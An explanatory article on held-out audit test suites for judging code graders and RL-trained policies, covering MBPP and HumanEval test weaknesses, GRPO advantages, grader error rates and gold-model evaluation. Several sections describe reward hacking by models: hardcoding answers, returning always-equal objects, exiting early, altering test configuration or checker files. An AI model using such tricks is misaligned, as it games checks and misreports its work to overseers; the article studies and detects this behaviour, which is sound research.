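# Held-out audit test suites for comparing graders and trained policies, and how overlap with training tests distorts the comparison

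## Why a policy trained on tests needs a second set of tests

Language models learn to write code partly by trial and error. A developer gives the model a programming task, runs its program against a set of tests, and adjusts the model to make passing programs more likely. This is reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from a score (the reward) rather than from examples to copy. The model being trained is called the policy, and whatever turns its answers into rewards is called the grader. For code, the grader is usually a test suite, which is a list of inputs, each paired with the output a correct program must return.

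A test suite checks a program on a handful of inputs, but the task covers every input the program might receive. If a policy's score rises on the training suite (the tests that determine its reward), the policy may have become better at programming or only better at passing those tests, and nobody can tell which from the score. An audit suite is meant to tell these two cases apart. It is a separate set of tests that does not affect the reward and is the same for all graders and policies.

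### One task and three tests

A small example comes from MBPP, short for Mostly Basic Programming Problems, a collection of Python exercises that Austin, Odena and colleagues (2021), in *Program Synthesis with Large Language Models*, assembled at Google. Task 11 asks for a function that removes the first and last occurrence of a given character from a string. It comes with three tests:

```python
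assert remove_Occ("hello", "l") == "heo"
assert remove_Occ("abcda", "a") == "bcd"
assert remove_Occ("PHP", "P") == "H"
```

Here is a program that does what the task asks:

```python
def remove_Occ(s, ch):
    i = s.find(ch)               # first occurrence
    if i >= 0:
        s = s[:i] + s[i+1:]
    j = s.rfind(ch)              # last one still there
    if j >= 0:
        s = s[:j] + s[j+1:]
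    return s
```

And here is one that does something else:

```python
def remove_Occ(s, ch):
    return s.replace(ch, "")     # deletes every occurrence
```

One task asks for a program that deletes the first and last occurrence of a given character from a string. A program that deletes every occurrence also passes the task's three tests, because no string in them contains the character more than twice. Austin and colleagues noticed the gap because all the solutions their best model wrote for this task deleted every occurrence. They added a test with the string "hellolloll", for which a correct program returns "helollol" and a program that deletes every occurrence returns "heoo".

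A false positive is a wrong answer that a grader accepts, and a false negative is a correct answer that it rejects. False negatives often start with the task statement. Liu, Xia and colleagues (2023) point out in *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?* that many statements are too vague to determine what a program should do with unusual inputs, so a capable model can interpret the task sensibly and still fail the tests. An error in a test's expected output can also make a correct program fail.

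### The benchmarks behind most of the evidence

MBPP has 974 tasks. Crowd workers wrote each one as a short statement, a reference solution (a program taken as correct) and three tests. The model's prompt normally includes all three tests, which *PaT* (2026), a paper on code generation, describes as a possible leak of the answers. HumanEval has 164 hand-written tasks, each with the signature and description of a Python function for the model to complete. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), who built it at OpenAI, report an average of 7.7 tests per task in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, while Liu and colleagues count 9.6.

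Liu and colleagues thought these numbers far too low. In one of their examples, a HumanEval task asks for the sorted common elements of two lists. ChatGPT's program sorted the elements but then converted the list to a set, which does not keep the order. The original tests happened not to expose this error. Liu and colleagues built EvalPlus, which extends existing benchmarks with automatically generated tests. HumanEval+, the extended HumanEval, averages 764.1 tests per task. For MBPP+, *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (Zhang, 2026) reports 105.4 extra tests per task, compared with 3.1 original ones, across the 378 MBPP tasks in that study.

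The name MBPP+ can refer to two different graders. EvalPlus's official score requires a program to pass both the original and the extra tests, whereas Zhang runs only the extra tests. A program can pass the extra tests but fail an original one, in which case it passes Zhang's grader and fails EvalPlus's.

A larger test suite can also contain wrong tests. MBPP task 806 asks for the longest run of capital letters in a string, and EvalPlus computed the expected outputs for its extra tests by running the dataset's reference solution. That solution has a bug that overwrites the running maximum instead of keeping the larger value. For the string "Aaa", the expected output is therefore 0, although the right answer is 1. Zhang counted wrong expected outputs in 48 of this task's 102 extra tests, so every correct program fails the suite.

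### How a test result becomes a reward

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains a model using rewards set by a mechanical check of its answers, rather than by a person's opinion or a model trained to predict that opinion. In mathematics, the check may compare a final answer with a stored one. A program can't be checked against a single stored text, because two correct programs can look nothing alike. Chen and colleagues therefore argued that models that write code should be judged by the standard human developers already use, which is whether the program passes its unit tests. RLVR uses the same standard to set the reward. The training system extracts the program from the model's answer, runs it in an isolated environment and records the test results.

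Under all-tests scoring, the reward is 1 if the program passes every test and 0 otherwise. Under fraction scoring, it is the share of tests passed. The program that deletes every occurrence gets a reward of 1 under both.

Many code-training runs then use an algorithm called GRPO, for group relative policy optimization, which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. One step begins with a task and a group of answers to it, all sampled from the current policy. *DeepSeekMath* used 64 per question and Zhang uses 8. The grader scores each answer, and the algorithm converts the scores into advantages by subtracting the group's mean and dividing by its standard deviation:

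$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \operatorname{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\operatorname{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

Here $r_i$ is the reward of answer $i$ and $G$ is the size of the group. *DeepSeekMath* took its rewards from a learned model. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) uses the same formula with a verifier's 0 or 1 as the reward, which is the form that matters here. Every token (a word or piece of a word) in an answer receives that answer's advantage. The update raises the probability of tokens in answers with a positive advantage and lowers it for tokens in answers with a negative advantage. A clipping rule removes the incentive to move any token's probability very far in one update.

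So an answer's advantage depends only on how it compares with the other answers to the same prompt, as the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) stresses. Suppose the policy writes eight programs for task 11. Two are correct, three delete every occurrence, and three fail outright. The table compares the advantages under the three original tests with those a faultless grader would produce.

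| Program | Number in group | Reward, three tests | Advantage | Reward, faultless grader | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 2 | 1 | +0.77 | 1 | +1.73 |
| Deletes every occurrence | 3 | 1 | +0.77 | 0 | −0.58 |
| Fails outright | 3 | 0 | −1.29 | 0 | −0.58 |

With the three tests, the wrong program gets the same advantage as the correct one, whereas a faultless grader would have given it a negative advantage. The correct programs' advantage falls by more than half, because three wrong programs now share the top reward in the group. Zhang notes that the two kinds of program consist of different tokens, so the changes they cause inside the model are not identical. But the reward doesn't distinguish between them, and the same holds for any reinforcement learning algorithm that uses the suite's results as its only evidence of correctness.

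Changing the advantage formula does not stop training from reinforcing false positives. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) proposes a variant, Dr. GRPO, that drops the division by the standard deviation and a correction for answer length. According to the practical guide *What Broke & Why* (2026), the reason for dropping the division is that a nearly unanimous group has a small standard deviation, and dividing by it inflates the advantages. If one program in eight passes, its advantage is +2.65 with the division and +0.88 without. Dropping the division reduces this inflation, but if the program that passed is a false positive, both versions still reinforce it and nothing else in the group.

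At the other extreme, all eight programs may delete every occurrence, as all of Austin and colleagues' samples did. Then every reward is 1, which is also the mean, so every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from the task. A weak suite can therefore also do harm by leaving in place an error that a better suite would have corrected.

Zhang argues that false positives from weak tests don't average out like noise over a long run. The same wrong program passes the same weak tests every time the policy writes it, so the policy is repeatedly rewarded for one particular mistake on one particular task.

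### Three ways for a training score to rise

The first is the one everybody hopes for: the policy writes more correct programs.

The training score can also rise without the policy exploiting the tests. Some of its programs are genuine attempts at the task that are wrong, but the tests are too weak to fail them. As training goes on, wrong programs that pass can replace wrong programs that fail. Suppose a policy attempts 100 tasks and solves 40, while 6 of its wrong programs also pass (false positives), for a score of 46. If it later scores 55, the training record looks the same whether it now solves 50 tasks with 5 false positives or still solves 40 with 15.

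In the third case, the policy produces code that exploits the grader. Austin and colleagues found a mild example in a model that had never been rewarded for passing tests. The task was to check whether a number is a Woodall number, one in the sequence 1, 7, 23, 63, 159, 383 and so on. The prompt included three tests, in which 383 was the only Woodall number. The model wrote a function that returns true for 383 and false for everything else.

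Other exploits target how the tests run instead of what they check, and Zhang lists several that researchers have studied. A Python program can return an object whose equality method always returns true, so any comparison with the expected output succeeds. It can exit with a success code before the tests run. It can also add a configuration file that the testing tool loads automatically and that changes how the tool reports failures.

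A program that deletes every occurrence is a failed attempt at the stated task, but one that looks for the number 383 or redefines equality makes sense only as a response to the grader. People often call the second kind deliberate, which is harmless as long as the word describes the code. You can usually tell the two apart by reading the program, but the reward is 1 in either case.

The distinction also affects the remedy. New inputs expose the Woodall function and the program that deletes every occurrence, but an object whose equality check always returns true will pass however many new tests are added. An auditor therefore has to change how the comparison runs as well as what it compares.

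Some doubtful passes don't fit neatly into this scheme. In *Themis*, a framework for generating tests, Ye, Liu and colleagues also worry about "slow positives", programs that give the right output but take far longer than they should. Whether such a program is wrong depends on whether the task sets a time limit, and many tasks don't specify one.

### Two graders, two rulers

A developer who wants to know whether stricter tests make for better training can compare two training runs, or arms, that are identical except for the grader. In Zhang's study, both arms use the same model, the same 250 MBPP tasks and the same amount of computation, but the original tests determine the reward in one arm and the extra tests determine it in the other. The arms' training scores can't be usefully compared, because each score comes from a different set of tests.

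Five of the eight programs in the table pass the three original tests, a score of 62.5%, but a faultless grader passes only two, or 25%. Both scores are for the same programs from the same policy, so the gap comes from the grading alone. A higher score in the arm with weak tests could therefore reflect a better policy or an easier grader. Stricter suites can also distort the comparison, because a suite with false negatives, like the one for task 806, lowers the score of a policy that has learned the task.

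The developer needs an audit suite, which is one set of tests applied in the same way to both policies, neither of which has been rewarded for passing it. The developer can also check the graders by running the audit suite on the programs that each training suite accepted, which exposes some of the false positives among them. In a table with a row for each policy and a column for each suite, the audit suite's column is the one in which the rows are comparable. Ye and colleagues follow the same logic when they plot the training rewards of three runs, which differ in their tests and partly in their tasks, beside the results of all three on a single outside benchmark.

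This works only if the audit tests are independent of the training tests. An audit suite that repeated the three tests of task 11 would accept the program that deletes every occurrence, just as the training suite did.

### New tests on old tasks, and tests on held-out tasks

An audit suite can be new in two ways, and each measures something different. It can apply new tests to tasks the policy trained on, as the "hellolloll" test does for task 11, or it can use held-out tasks, which the policy never trained on.

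New tests on a task the policy trained on show whether training rewarded correct programs. If the policy trained on task 11 and its program fails on "hellolloll", the training suite rewarded an incorrect program. If the program passes, it is probably correct, but the policy may have reached that solution through hundreds of rewarded attempts at task 11 without getting any better at other string exercises.

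Held-out tasks address the second worry, because a solution fitted to task 11 is of no use on a different task, but they do not address the first. If a held-out task has only three weak tests, honest mistakes slip past them just as they did in training, and a policy that has become more prone to such mistakes may even appear to have improved. A convincing audit of what a policy has learned therefore needs tasks that are new to the policy and tests strong enough to catch wrong programs on them. Zhang sets aside 128 MBPP tasks, adds the 164 tasks of HumanEval+, and uses the extra tests as the grader throughout. Zhang does not treat the reward on the training tasks as a measure of what the policy learned.

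The literature uses "held-out" in two senses. Austin and colleagues write that solutions generalize to "held-out test cases", meaning new tests on the same task, while Zhang uses "held-out" to describe tasks. A claim that a policy does well on held-out tests can mean either, so a reader has to find out which before comparing it with other claims.

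## How one audit suite compares graders and trained policies

A developer can use an audit suite to find out which grader judges programs most accurately and which is best to train on. To compare accuracy, the developer has every grader judge the same fixed pool of programs and checks their judgments against labels from the audit suite. To compare graders for training, the developer trains a separate policy with each one and uses the audit suite to score the programs the policies write. The fixed-pool comparison often can't replace the training comparison, even though it takes minutes instead of many hours on expensive hardware.

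### Grading a fixed pool of programs

Suppose a policy writes 100 programs and the audit suite accepts 40 of them. For now, assume the audit suite makes no mistakes, so 40 programs are correct and 60 are wrong. Two graders judge the same 100 programs. The loose grader accepts all 40 correct programs and 24 wrong ones, while the strict grader accepts 30 correct programs and 3 wrong ones.

A grader's true-positive rate (TPR) is the share of correct programs that it accepts, and its false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of wrong programs that it accepts. Subtracting the second from the first gives Youden's index, which Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, take from a statistics paper of 1950:

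$$J = \mathrm{TPR} - \mathrm{FPR}$$

| Grader | Correct programs accepted | Wrong programs accepted | TPR | FPR | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loose | 40 of 40 | 24 of 60 | 1.00 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| Strict | 30 of 40 | 3 of 60 | 0.75 | 0.05 | 0.70 |

A perfect grader has a J of 1. A grader that accepts correct and wrong programs at the same rate has a J of 0, and one that accepts wrong programs at a higher rate has a negative J. Plain accuracy is less useful because it depends on the mix of correct and wrong programs. If 90 of the 100 programs were correct, a grader that accepted everything would be right 90% of the time, but its J would be 0.

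When training rewards are 0 or 1, the index J is the amount by which the average reward of correct programs exceeds that of wrong ones. Rad and colleagues show that under GRPO, the gap in average advantage between correct and wrong programs is J divided by the standard deviation of the rewards. In the group of eight programs for task 11, the three original tests accepted both correct programs and three of the six wrong ones, so J was 0.5. The standard deviation of the rewards was 0.48, which gives a gap of 1.03. This matches the average advantages in the table, which are +0.77 for the correct programs and −0.26 for the wrong ones.

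J weights false positives and false negatives equally, but one may harm training more than the other. In *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies of grader errors, Gupta and Joshi (2026) cite an experiment in which Rad and colleagues held J at 0.3 and varied the mix of errors. The policy scored 16.0 when most errors were false negatives and 14.6 when most were false positives, compared with 20.8 under clean rewards. It is therefore better to report both error rates alongside J.

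Published "false-positive rates" may use different denominators. Zhang measures a task's "leakiness" as the share of accepted programs that the extra tests reject. By that measure, the loose grader above scores 24 out of 64, or 37.5%, rather than 40%. The two numbers are close here, but if the pool held only 10 wrong programs and the grader accepted 4 of them, the FPR would still be 40% and the leakiness would be far lower.

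### Buggy and strict checkers

Ray (2026), in *Before the Model Learns the Bug*, applied the fixed-pool method to graders before any training. Ray generated the answers by rule (fuzzing) rather than sampling them from a model. Each rule produces a particular kind of answer, such as a program that prints the expected text without returning it, so the correct label is known in advance. Ray ran each answer through two checkers, one deliberately buggy and one stricter, and recorded both verdicts. The buggy math checker accepted an answer if its first number was right, wherever that number appeared. The buggy checker for tool calls (structured requests that a model sends to other software, here in JSON) looked only for the required fields and ignored their values. The buggy code checker ran only the visible tests and also accepted printed text.

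The table gives averages over ten runs with different random seeds.

| Kind of answer | Answers per run | Of which wrong | FPR, buggy checker | FPR, strict checker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Math | 200 | 120 | 0.832 | 0 |
| Tool calls | 500 | 500 | 0.869 | 0 |
| Code | 100 | 100 | 0.557 | 0 |

Ray then added the missing checks one by one. For code, the buggy checker accepted 55 of 100 wrong programs. Requiring the program to return its result rather than print it cut this to 26, and adding hidden tests cut it to 0. A developer can act on such results because they link each repair to the errors it removes.

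The zeros in the last column are weaker evidence than they look. The pools for code and tool calls contain no correct answers, so TPR and J can't be calculated, and a checker that rejected everything would also score 0. For example, when Ray ran an existing tool, jsonschema, on 80 wrong tool calls, it accepted none, but only because it couldn't parse any of them. Ray reports this as zero coverage rather than a success.

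A smaller HumanEval-style pool does contain both kinds of program, 4 correct and 16 wrong. The buggy checker accepted all 20, so its J was 0 and its verdicts didn't distinguish correct programs from wrong ones. The strict checker accepted only the 4 correct programs, so its J was 1. Because the 20 programs were written to expose known bugs, they can't show how often such bugs occur in practice.

Ray also replayed math answers through math-verify, an open-source checker used in real training. It accepted 10 of 60 wrong answers. All ten had the right value somewhere in the text but lacked the final-answer format that Ray's strict checker required. These are false positives only if the task requires that format.

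### Scoring the policies that the graders train

The training comparison uses two policies that start from the same model, one trained with the loose suite and the other with the strict suite. The table shows invented percentages of programs that pass each suite on the training tasks. Bold marks the scores that determined a policy's reward.

| Policy | Loose suite | Strict suite | Audit suite |
|---|---|---|---|
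| Starting policy | 46 | 38 | 40 |
| Trained on the loose suite | **68** | 47 | 50 |
| Trained on the strict suite | 57 | **55** | 52 |

The policy trained with the loose suite has a training score of 68, compared with 55 for the policy trained with the strict suite. On the audit suite, the strict-suite policy leads by 2 points.

The audit column is the common measure because no policy was trained on the audit tests. The loose suite's column also applies one set of tests to every policy, but it favors the policy that was trained on those tests. That policy leads by 11 points in the loose suite's column, and the policy trained on the strict suite leads by 8 points in the strict suite's column.

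The other columns are still useful for checking how much of a training gain also appears in the audit. The loose suite's score was 6 points above the audit score for the starting policy, and 18 points above it after training on the loose suite. So 12 of the 22 points that this policy gained on the loose suite did not appear in its audit score. A full table would also have an audit column for held-out tasks, since the current audit column covers only tasks that both policies trained on.

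Zhang's design falls slightly short of this ideal because the tests on the held-out tasks came from the same generator as the stricter arm's training tests. If that generator tends to use an odd convention, the stricter arm has already been trained on it.

The audit score must also count all of a policy's programs, including those its own grader rejected. In one arm of Zhang's main experiment, 50.0% of all training programs passed both the original tests and the extra ones, close to the 50.4% that passed the extra tests in the other arm. Counting only the programs that passed the original tests raises the first figure to 82%, which makes that arm look much better than the other.

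The same layout works when the graders are language models. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes policies trained on medical and science questions, where a grading model checks each answer against a list of criteria. The weaker grader, GPT-4o-mini, agreed with a reference panel of models on 76–82% of verdicts, and the stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B, on 92%. The same panel then scored the policies trained with each grader. For those trained with the stronger grader, the panel's scores stayed close to the training rewards. In medicine, the panel rejected 15–21% of the criteria that the stronger grader newly credited during training, with no upward trend. With the weaker grader, according to Gupta and Joshi, that share rose from 39% to 65%.

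On 78.4% of prompts, judges who saw no list of criteria still preferred the starting model to the policy trained with the stronger grader. The panel scored all policies on one scale, but only on what the lists of criteria covered.

### Why the more accurate grader can train the worse policy

The strict grader in the example accepted only 3 of 60 wrong programs. Suppose all three make the same mistake, which the grader's tests don't check for. Training makes this mistake more likely, because it earns a reward, and makes the other 57 wrong programs less likely. The trained policy might then write 80 correct programs and 20 wrong ones, 12 of which make the rewarded mistake. The grader's FPR is now 12 out of 20, or 60%, even though its tests have not changed, because a grader's error rate depends on the pool of programs it grades, and training is meant to change that pool.

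Rad and colleagues' theory assumes that a grader's errors are random once you know whether a program is correct. Under that assumption, the sign of J determines the outcome. If J is positive, wrong programs die out, and errors only slow the process. If J is 0, the policy drifts, and if J is negative, wrong programs take over. These predictions fit their experiments, in which they added random errors to the rewards of a small model learning to write Python. A test suite's errors are repeatable, which breaks the assumption, so a positive J measured before training is encouraging but does not guarantee that the rewarded mistakes will die out.

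Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) found in *From Accuracy to Robustness* that the grader that scored better on a fixed pool of answers trained a worse policy. They graded math answers with a rule-based checker, then used a small language model to recheck the answers the rules had rejected. Fine-tuning the model for this job raised its recall (another name for the TPR) from 0.49 to 0.62 and its precision (the share of accepted answers that are correct) from 0.68 to 0.73. But the best policy trained with the fine-tuned model averaged 55.6 on a set of math benchmarks, compared with 57.3 for the version without fine-tuning and 55.0 for the rules alone.

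To find out why, Huang and colleagues sampled answers to 1,000 training questions at each checkpoint and had GPT-4o, a much stronger model, judge them. After about 450 training iterations, the fine-tuned grader's rewards rose sharply, but GPT-4o's scores did not, and they later fell steeply. The policy had learned to answer with a single symbol such as "{" or with long gibberish, and the grader accepted both. This weakness had barely affected the grader's measured accuracy because the fixed pool consisted of genuine attempts at math problems.

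The version without fine-tuning was also easy to fool. In a separate test, answers consisting of empty symbols fooled it 23.6% of the time, yet the policy never learned to use them. Huang and colleagues suspect that their policy wasn't strong enough to find the weakness. If they are right, even a training run in which the policy never exploits the grader is evidence that the grader is reliable only for policies of similar ability.

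A fixed-pool comparison can also fail because it measures the wrong thing. *SWE-RM* (Shum, Hui and colleagues, 2025) compared two learned graders for software repair that were almost equally good at picking the best of several attempts, raising the share of solved tasks by 4.7 and 4.5 percentage points. When the graders were used for training, performance improved steadily with one, but training collapsed with the other.

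Picking a winner requires only that a correct attempt get the top score, whereas training uses the scores of all the attempts. Shum and colleagues found that the two graders differed by 0.095 in AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen correct attempt scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one. The better grader's scores were also about three times closer to the actual chance of being correct. A more thorough comparison on a fixed pool would have distinguished these two graders, though one pair is weak evidence about graders in general.

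Even a grader that ranks answers perfectly can train a policy poorly. In an experiment reported in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025), a reward model (a model trained to score answers) ranked every pair of answers correctly but gave them nearly equal scores. It produced a worse policy than less accurate reward models whose scores were more spread out. Likewise, a policy learns nothing from even a faultless test suite on a task it never solves.

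A fixed pool can still rule out bad graders, but it is poor at ranking good ones. Gupta and Joshi cite one study in which graders with an accuracy of 81% or less left the policy worse than it started, while graders with 92% or more improved it. They recommend measuring both error rates on the policy's own answers at the start and end of training, which would reveal the kind of shift in the example above.

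### Keeping the comparison fair

A difference in audit scores is evidence about the graders only if the arms are otherwise identical. Zhang's two arms used the same model, tasks, amount of computation (400 training steps), prompts, optimizer settings and random seeds. A seed fixes the random choices in a run, such as the order of tasks and the sampling of answers, so two arms with the same seed can start out alike. For four of the five seeds in Zhang's main experiment, the arms' first batches of programs were identical. Sampling at audit time must also match, and Zhang drew eight programs per task from both arms at the same temperature, which controls how varied the samples are.

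Both policies should also attempt the same audit tasks. Tasks vary widely in difficulty, so if each policy had its own random selection, one might get an easier set. With paired tasks, the comparison uses the difference between the two policies on each task, and difficulty largely cancels out. Zhang had 292 such pairs.

Eight programs on each of 292 tasks make 2,336 programs per policy, and 11,680 per arm over five seeds. But all the programs from one training run share that run's random variation, so they aren't independent trials of a grader. Zhang therefore treats the seed as the unit of inference, which leaves five differences, one per seed. Having so few differences limits how strong a result some statistical tests can produce. One common test counts how many of the 32 ways of flipping the signs of the five differences give a result at least as extreme as the real one, so its p-value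 can never fall below 1/32, or about 0.031.

Developers often want to know whether a cheaper or looser grader does any real harm. They can check this with a non-inferiority test. The developer decides in advance how large a loss would matter (the margin), and the grader passes only if the data rule out a loss that large. A finding of "no significant difference" is not enough, because a small, noisy study is likely to produce one even when the grader does real harm.

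Suppose the strict arm leads the loose arm by 0.5, −0.3, 0.9, 0.1 and −0.2 points on five seeds. The average lead is 0.2, and a standard calculation gives a one-sided 95% upper bound of about 0.7. If the margin is 1.5 points, the loose grader passes the test. Suppose instead that the leads are four times as spread out around the same average. The upper bound rises to about 2.1 and the loose grader fails, even though the average lead is the same and is still not significant.

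Zhang fixed this margin of 1.5 points before collecting even pilot data, and the measured upper bound was 0.75. The timing matters because anyone who has seen the results can choose a margin that fits them. The pass showed only that any loss was probably below the margin, for that model and length of training. Zhang notes that with this much noise, the study could not reliably detect true differences between roughly 0.2 and 1.5 points.

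A developer should also choose which checkpoints to compare and which models to train before looking at the scores. Picking each arm's best checkpoint by its audit score uses the audit suite for selection. Of the 46 studies in Gupta and Joshi's survey that trained a policy, 44 used a model from Alibaba's Qwen family, so a difference between graders may partly reflect how Qwen models respond to them. Zhang repeated the whole design with two other model families.

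### The gold reward model

Researchers were scoring every trained policy with one grader that never affects the reward before the current work on test suites. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) did this at OpenAI in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, which studied reward models that learn to predict which of two answers a person would prefer. Because human judgments were too expensive to collect at every stage of training, they treated one large reward model, with 6 billion parameters, as the truth and called it the gold model. They used its labels on 100,000 pairs of answers to train smaller proxy models, from 3 million to 3 billion parameters. When they optimized policies against the proxies, the gold score rose at first and later fell, while the proxy score kept climbing.

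They described the gold score as a function of how far the policy had moved from its starting point. The distance is $d = \sqrt{D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{init}})}$, where the KL divergence under the root measures how much the policy's probabilities for its answers differ from the starting policy's. The formula depends on the method of optimization. In best-of-*n* sampling, the starting policy writes *n* answers and the proxy picks one, with no training of the policy at all. For this method and for reinforcement learning, the gold scores followed

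$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\mathrm{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

The gold score starts at 0. Roughly, $\alpha$ describes how quickly optimization helps at first and $\beta$ how quickly the benefit erodes, and both are fitted separately for each method. For best-of-*n*, the gold score peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$ and returns to 0 at $d = \alpha/\beta$. For reinforcement learning, it peaks at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$. Gao and colleagues doubt that the reinforcement learning formula for the gold score holds at very small distances, where its slope becomes infinite. They chose the best-of-*n* formula using data up to *n* = 1,000, and it then correctly predicted results up to *n* = 60,000.

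They also warn against using the distance to compare methods. Reinforcement learning moves a policy much further than best-of-*n* does for the same gain, partly because a policy can change in ways unrelated to the reward. The distance is still a sensible axis for comparing several runs of one method.

In the policy-by-suite table, the gold score would be the audit column. It was an unusually clean measure because the experiment defined the gold model as the truth and trained the proxies on its labels. An audit suite, however, has errors, and its tests should come from a different source than the training tests.

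Later researchers kept the method but replaced the gold model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) covers training methods without a separate reward model and uses GPT-4's preferences as the gold score. The reinforcement-learning formula fitted those results too, with half the error of a quadratic curve. Huang and colleagues use GPT-4o in the same way, but plot the scores against training iterations rather than distance.

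Researchers now also accept that policies can fool the gold grader. Gupta and Joshi describe a study in which policies trained against a reasoning model learned to write answers that fooled the gold grader as well, and won 89.6% of comparisons on a creative-writing benchmark. An audit score from a language model can therefore rise because the policy fools the grader, just as a training score can.

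### What a failed hidden test proves

A program that passes the training tests but fails the audit tests suggests that the policy was gaming the grader, and *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) shows when that conclusion is safe. Its environment is based on an arithmetic game in which the player must combine given numbers to reach a target. The model receives two Python files, one with the numbers and a blank for its answer and the other with the function that checks the answer, and it may edit both. Its reward depends on whether the check in the edited files passes. A separate calculation, which does not affect the reward, tests the model's answer against the original numbers and target.

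In this game, if a solution passes in the edited files but fails on the original problem, the model changed the problem or the checker. No honest mistake produces that combination, so Khalifa and colleagues can count exploits exactly. They trained eight models directly with reinforcement learning, and two learned to cheat. They fine-tuned the other six on about 15,600 solutions by a stronger model, 1.2% of which cheated, and then applied the same reinforcement learning. One of the six, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, ended up cheating on 96.3% of problems, always by altering the checking function.

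Exploitation can't be identified with the same certainty on ordinary programming tasks. Khalifa and colleagues also tested their models on HumanEval and on problems from the practice site LeetCode, with up to three visible tests per problem and the rest hidden. They say that passing the visible tests and failing the hidden ones is not by itself evidence of exploitation, and they give examples that illustrate this.

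In one LeetCode problem, the program had to rearrange and reduce the numbers in a list so that the list started at 1 and never rose by more than 1 at a time. The model wrote a sensible general method but, through an ordinary bug, did not set the first number to 1. The program passed because every visible test happened to include a 1. In a HumanEval task on sums of squares, another program stored the answers to the two visible cases. Both programs can fail hidden tests, but only the second is an exploit.

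The audit test may also be wrong, like many of the extra tests for task 806, so an audit failure shows only that the program and the test disagree. Someone has to confirm that the test is sound before calling the failure a false positive, and examine how the program works before calling it an exploit.

Khalifa and colleagues used a small language model to look for copied test values and hardcoded answers. Its agreement with human annotators, corrected for chance, was between 0.60 and 0.81 on a scale where 1 is perfect. They calculated the exploit rate only among programs that passed the visible tests. Otherwise, a model that failed every visible test would get a rate of zero merely because it couldn't program. On HumanEval, the rate for Qwen2.5-Coder-7B rose from 4% before this training to 41% after it.

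## How an audit suite is built and checked for its own errors

Unlike the suites in the worked examples so far, real audit suites make errors, and an auditor needs to know roughly how many before trusting a small difference between two policies.

The auditor also needs to know how independent the audit suite is of the training suite. An audit test can repeat a training input or take its expected output from the same faulty program, or its author may have overlooked the same part of the task. The source of the audit tests mostly determines which of these risks remain.

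### Holding back part of an existing suite

The easiest method is to set aside some of the tests a task already has. Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2026) did this in *EvilGenie* with 154 hard problems from LiveCodeBench, a collection of algorithmic programming problems. They removed a random 30% of each problem's tests, up to 10, and gave the rest to coding agents, which are language models that can edit files and run programs. They did not tell the agents that any tests were missing.

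Three commercial agents attempted the 145 problems whose statements and tests agree. Nine of their programs passed every visible test but failed at least one held-back test. A review found that five of the nine were exploits or shortcuts that don't solve the general problem, and the other four were honest attempts that each failed one held-back test. Three more shortcuts, all by one agent, passed every test, including the held-back ones, because the problem's tests covered its possible inputs poorly.

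Gabor and colleagues wanted to detect exploits, so they count the four honest failures as false alarms. An auditor who wants to measure correctness would count them as correct detections, because that audit should also catch honest mistakes. The three missed shortcuts are errors for either purpose.

A random part of a suite misses every bug that the whole suite misses. For example, holding back one of task 11's three tests would not expose the program that deletes every occurrence. Held-back tests can also have the same mistakes as visible ones. On nine further LiveCodeBench problems, either the original grader accepts only one of several valid outputs or the tests break the problem's own rules, so a held-back test is no fairer than a visible one. Tests held back from the original suite are therefore mainly useful for catching programs that memorized the visible answers.

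### A second suite with a different author

Researchers studying automatic program repair faced the same difficulty before language models could write useful code. Smith and colleagues (2015), in *Is the Cure Worse Than the Disease?*, examined tools that keep changing a faulty program until it passes its tests. The faulty programs were student submissions to an introductory course, and each assignment had two test suites. The instructor wrote one, and a tool generated the other by analyzing a correct program to find inputs that take different paths through it.

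Smith and colleagues let the repair tools use one suite and then ran the repaired programs on the other. Many repairs that passed the first suite failed part of the second, and some broke behavior that was correct in the student's original program.

This is a stronger check than holding back tests, because the instructor and the tool chose their inputs in unrelated ways, so an oversight would stay hidden only if it occurred in both sets. But if the program treated as correct had been based on a misreading of the assignment, the suite the tool generated from it would contain the same misreading.

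### Generated inputs and a reference solution

Few tasks come with two suites, and writing a second one by hand is slow. EvalPlus automates most of the work. Liu and colleagues used it to build HumanEval+ in four steps:

1. They showed ChatGPT a task's reference solution and some of its existing tests, and asked for difficult new inputs. Three prompts produced about 30 seed inputs per task.
2. A program then altered the seeds according to their data type. It added 1 to an integer or subtracted 1, and it removed, repeated or replaced parts of strings and lists. Each valid result joined the pool for further alteration, with a target of 1,000 new inputs per task.
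3. For 83 of the 164 tasks, hand-written checks discarded inputs that the task does not allow, such as a negative number where only positive ones make sense.
4. The reference solution ran on every remaining input, and its output became the expected output.

The added tests lowered GPT-4's score from 88.4% to 76.2% and ChatGPT's from 73.2% to 63.4%. They also changed the order of some models, which shows that a weak audit suite can rank models incorrectly. Phind-CodeLlama, an open model, scored slightly below ChatGPT on the original tests (71.3%) but above it on the extended suite (67.1%).

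Repeatedly altering the seeds produces inputs that the original author never thought of, so these inputs are more independent than held-back ones. But the seeds were based on examples from the original tests, and a generator can reproduce an input already in the training suite. Only comparing the two suites' inputs can rule out such duplicates.

The expected outputs depend on the reference solution, so one bug in it can invalidate a large share of a task's tests, as happened with MBPP task 806. For HumanEval+, Liu and colleagues guarded against this by writing new reference solutions for all 164 tasks and comparing them with the originals. They found defects in 18 of the originals (11%). Ten had faulty logic, five mishandled unusual inputs, and three were too slow.

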